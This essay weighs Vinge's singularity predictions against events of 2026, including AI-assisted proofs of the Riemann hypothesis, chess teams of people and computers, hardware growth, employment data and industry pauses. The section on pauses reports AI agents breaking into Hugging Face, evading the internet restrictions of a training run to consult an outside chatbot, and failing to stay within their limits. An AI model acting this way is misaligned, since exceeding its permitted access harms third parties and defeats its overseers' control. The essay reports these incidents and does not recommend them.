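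*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect how much work companies have automated, or whether oversight can keep up. It proposes that companies also track other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of wages. If a laboratory raised computing from half of its research budget to nine tenths, machines might be replacing people, or the laboratory might just be running larger experiments. Tracking the computing that agents use to think separately from the computing used for their experiments would distinguish these cases. It would also supply the data that Whitfill and Wu lacked when they tried to measure how well thinking and experiments can replace each other.

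## Vinge's predictions against the record of 2026

Vinge expected research to speed up, and he also made predictions about hardware, jobs, governments and the researchers themselves. Most of these can now be compared with events. His main prediction, that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, still has four years to run.

### Superhuman intelligence by 2030

In the notes for his 2007 talk, Vinge described the singularity as the arrival of creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". AI has come closest to this standard in mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers.

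The most famous result of autumn 2026 concerns prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and 1. They make up 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8 per cent up to a million. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed. He proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where it equals zero lie on a single line. If this proposal, the Riemann hypothesis, is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is wrong by at most roughly √x times the logarithm of x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a million million, and the hypothesis limits the error there to about 1.1 million, or 0.003 per cent.

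Howlett reported on 12 August, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made significant progress on a related problem. In October OpenAI's AI proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error to about x^a for some fixed a below 1. The full hypothesis would lower a to one half. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts unpacked this proof, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs.

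On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis and of a generalised version that covers a larger family of functions. He had developed it with Claude in about six weeks. The release consisted of some 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. He published no paper explaining the proof.

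Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why one computer can usefully check another's work. Claude is a statistical system that can make mistakes, while Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, that applies fixed rules of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

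The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
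4. Several proof checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

The third check matters because a computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard warned of this in a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, although he was already 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct.

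#### What people have understood

The checks are very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true, but they do not explain why. Alpöge said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later called this a joke and acknowledged that much of the code was unnecessary. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

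On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT independently checked the short version and found no errors.

Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page account of the ideas with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, but several intermediate results still lacked a readable proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which AI also helped to write. At the start of December, no independent reviewer had fully reviewed them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offers a short derivation but leaves one of the necessary bounds unproved.

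Vinge's 2007 talk includes a joke called "Edelson's Law", which holds that the number of important insights people are not having grows exponentially. He blamed this on human minds failing to keep up with technical progress. The joke fits this case, but AI also helped people catch up by shortening the proof within five days and drafting much of the explanation.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), it awards the prize only after a solution has appeared in an eligible publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Nobody can therefore win the prize before late 2028.

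#### What Alpöge contributed

Alpöge chose the problem and directed the search towards certain ideas, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admits he does not yet understand the whole proof. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state.

The evidence for this division of labour is mainly Alpöge's own account. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce the result, because the company was about to sell shares to the public. If he had exaggerated Claude's part, the formal checks would be just as convincing, but the case for superhuman intelligence would be weaker.

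A rival proof may show that humans could solve the problem unaided. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. He released an incomplete draft on the same day as Alpöge. The draft was 900 pages long, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, found it credible and saw no major gaps, though Masullo said it was not fit to submit.

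If Masullo's proof holds up, the clearest advantage of Alpöge and Claude was speed. Twelve years is about a hundred times as long as six weeks, a difference in speed that resembles Vinge's weak superhumanity. But the comparison overstates Claude's speed, because Alpöge had spent years preparing for the problem and Claude had learned from the work of earlier mathematicians.

#### The other results of the autumn

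On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each claimed to have proved Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, are different. The determinant and the permanent of a square grid of numbers illustrate the difference. Both combine the same products, but the determinant subtracts half of them and the permanent adds them all. The subtractions allow shortcuts, so the determinant of a 50 × 50 grid takes roughly 40,000 multiplications, while the best general methods for the permanent take more than a million billion. Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

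Lean accepted both proofs. But according to Anthropic's paper, quoted in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the match between the formal statement and the conjecture "was judged only by AI readers". Maynard's warning applies here, so this result has weaker support than the Riemann proof.

Physics is harder to check. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist visiting OpenAI, supplied a strategy for defining the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and most forces, on a grid of points rather than in continuous space and time. GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work, with parts formalised in Lean. Craig called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice", because major questions remain about what happens as the grid becomes finer.

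Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and OpenAI, used Astra to develop a proposed quantum theory of gravity. Other physicists dispute it, and nobody has verified it. A complete formal proof would show only that the theory's conclusions follow from its assumptions. Testing whether it describes nature would require experiments.

#### How much the mathematics proves

The Riemann hypothesis featured in arguments about AI before any system proved it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a machine that works on the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computers to help it calculate. Understanding AI quotes Yudkowsky as calling a proof "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". A warning sign named in advance deserves more weight than one chosen afterwards. But Bostrom's example was a machine that pursues a harmless goal without limit, and a correct proof is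 not evidence that Claude would do that.

The proof is also weak evidence about other kinds of work. Mathematical arguments suit an AI system because a checker can reject every mistake, but much other work has no such test. In the July trial with unpublished machine-learning papers, Claude agents completed the engineering but reached conclusions that the papers' authors rejected. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed to finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. These failures are evidence against superiority in every intellectual dimension.

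Vinge was right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005. By December 2026 it still had not arrived in the general sense he intended. Whether it will arrive by 2030 is still unknown, but the progress in mathematics between August and November makes that date easier to defend than it was a year earlier.

### Chess teams and the value of a human partner

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Vinge had proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, where the score would show how much the human player contributed.

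Kasparov played the first well-known match of this kind against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, with a computer beside each player. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explained that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters with strong programs. Kasparov concluded that a good method for working with the machines could matter more than strength at chess. For a time, such teams played better than either people or computers alone, as Vinge had hoped.

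A human probably no longer adds much to a chess program. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, allows computer help, but it is a poor test because nearly every top-level game now ends in a draw, so even a useful human contribution rarely changes the result. In ordinary games, the best programs are so much stronger than any person that a player who overrules them is more likely to do harm than good. Vinge's hope therefore proved right in chess, but only for a limited period.

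Mathematics may now be in a similar period. VentureBeat reports that a 16-year-old, much like the amateurs of 2005, solved several open problems in combinatorics with an AI system she ran from her laptop. Human contributions may remain useful for longer in mathematics than in chess, because a mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth answering, whereas the rules of chess fix the goal.

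### Hardware as the driver

Vinge based his dates mainly on the growth of computing power, and that growth continued. In June 1993, the leader of the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers was built by Thinking Machines Corporation, whose workshop Vinge cited. It performed about 60 billion calculations per second. In November 2024 the leader, El Capitan, performed about 1.7 billion billion. Speed had increased about 29 million times in 31 years, doubling roughly every 15 months.

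This increase far exceeds the factor of 1,000 that the workshop's optimists thought was missing. If the pessimists were right that the shortfall was a factor of ten billion, the largest computers are still about 340 times too weak. The success of language models is some evidence against the pessimists, but it does not refute them, because these models may achieve similar results in a different way from the brain.

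Vinge was also right about the importance of hardware. The neural networks behind today's systems need enormous numbers of calculations, and the methods that made them useful would have been impractical on the machines of 1993. But software also contributed a great deal, so no one could have predicted when these results would arrive from the hardware trend alone.

Vinge had named a stall in chip progress for lack of automated design as a sign of failure, and no such stall occurred. Processor clock speeds did largely level off after about 2005, but this was because faster chips produced too much heat, which was a physical limit and not a failure of design. Manufacturers responded by putting more processors on each chip. Engineers now use software to lay out chips with billions of transistors, and Google uses AlphaEvolve to help design its next AI chips.

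In Vinge's 2007 scenario, customers lose interest in better hardware. Alphabet's spending on AI infrastructure is evidence against this, and neither sign of failure has appeared.

### Unemployment at ever higher levels

In 1993 Vinge wrote that symbolic mathematics programs and computer-aided design had already relieved people of most low-level drudgery. He expected automation to spread to higher-level work, and true technological unemployment to follow. The first half of this forecast has held up well. AI systems now prove theorems and write most of the code at Anthropic, work that few people in 1993 would have called drudgery.

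The evidence for unemployment is much thinner. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University track young American workers. The title of their August 2026 update begins *No Widespread Displacement*, but they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

The gap is relative, so it does not show how many jobs have disappeared. A 19 per cent gap could mean that employment in the exposed jobs fell by 19 per cent while the comparison group stayed the same size, or that it rose by about 1 per cent while the comparison group grew by 25 per cent.

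Critics have also questioned whether AI caused the cuts in junior programming jobs. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, before AI could do much of a programmer's work. The Stanford team had tried to address this in earlier research by comparing workers within the same company. That comparison removes the effect of anything that affects all of a company's workers equally, but a company may still have cut its junior programmers for reasons other than AI.

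In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours. But their data ended in 2024, before capable agents were common.

If AI is causing the American gap, it fits Vinge's forecast of a shrinking elite, because companies would be keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. But the widespread unemployment he also forecast had not happened by late 2026. It could still happen if agents learn to do the experienced workers' jobs as well.

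### Pauses and calls to slow down

Vinge thought competition would defeat any attempt to hold AI back. Events in the autumn of 2026 tested this prediction for individual companies, but not for governments acting together.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its limits.

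Amodei argued for a general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Neither company could take the other two steps by itself, which is the problem Vinge described. In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

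The American government declined to impose a slowdown. On 29 September President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the next day. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after press reports that it had shelved GPT-6.1.

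These events fit Vinge's prediction. Companies gave up time and revenue for safety, which is more restraint than a simple theory of competition predicts. But the pauses were short, and their rivals kept going. His stronger claim, that progress would continue even if every government feared it, remains undecided because no group of governments has tried an agreement with inspections.

### Surprise to the researchers

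Vinge imagined that the decisive experiment would astonish the people who ran it. He also wrote that if computers were built into enough objects, people might feel that their artefacts as a whole "had suddenly wakened". Developers today are instead planning for AI that improves itself and measuring progress towards it. OpenAI has set a date for an automated researcher, Anthropic tracks the share of research that Claude leads, and safety policies define levels of self-improvement in advance.

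In the same essay, Vinge predicted that talk of the singularity would grow until the idea was commonplace before it happened, but that the event might still be a great surprise. The first part has come true. Altman writes about the singularity on his blog, and companies list recursive self-improvement among the risks in their stock-market filings.

People who expect a change can still be surprised by it. Alpöge knew the problem and the model very well, yet he wrote that Claude had left him in awe. Anthropic admitted in November that it had not recognised significant accelerations in its own development before they happened. VentureBeat reports that on 25 November Shane Legg brought forward his forecast for human-level AI, which had stood for nearly two decades. These people were surprised by the speed of a change they expected, whereas Vinge predicted that researchers would not expect the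 change at all. The record so far goes against him on that point, but the decisive event has not happened and may yet surprise the people who cause it.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that a break is approaching. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish the invention of new methods from the development of useful products and from their slow adoption by people and organisations. They argue that even if inventions come quickly, the economic effects would take decades.

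Electric motors are their best-known example. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had reorganized their buildings and work around many small motors and trained people to use them. Hospitals, courts and banks may be slower still to hand decisions to AI, because their mistakes can do serious harm and somebody is legally responsible for them. On this view, a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis does not transform the economy until people find uses for it and change how they work.

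The usual reply is that AI research needs very little adoption outside the companies that do it. A company that builds a better coding agent can give it to its own engineers the same day, without waiting for customers, regulators or a new factory layout. OpenAI's researchers greatly increased the work they gave to agents over a single summer. If the improved agents then help to build better ones, the cycle can continue while most of the economy has barely changed.

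But the loop still depends partly on the outside world. AI companies need chips, electricity and money, and much of the money comes from customers or from investors who expect customers. Slow adoption could therefore cut off the funds for larger experiments. Companies also need time to adopt new tools internally, as at Google, where people still edited most of the code changes in September.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against Vinge's forecast of rapid mass unemployment, because thousands of ordinary employers would have to reorganise their work for it to come true. Their case is weaker against an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a few companies eager to adopt their own products. Hospitals and factories would still take time to adopt those companies' discoveries. The Riemann proof has already met a similar delay. Computers certified it in a day, but mathematicians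 were still trying to read it in December.
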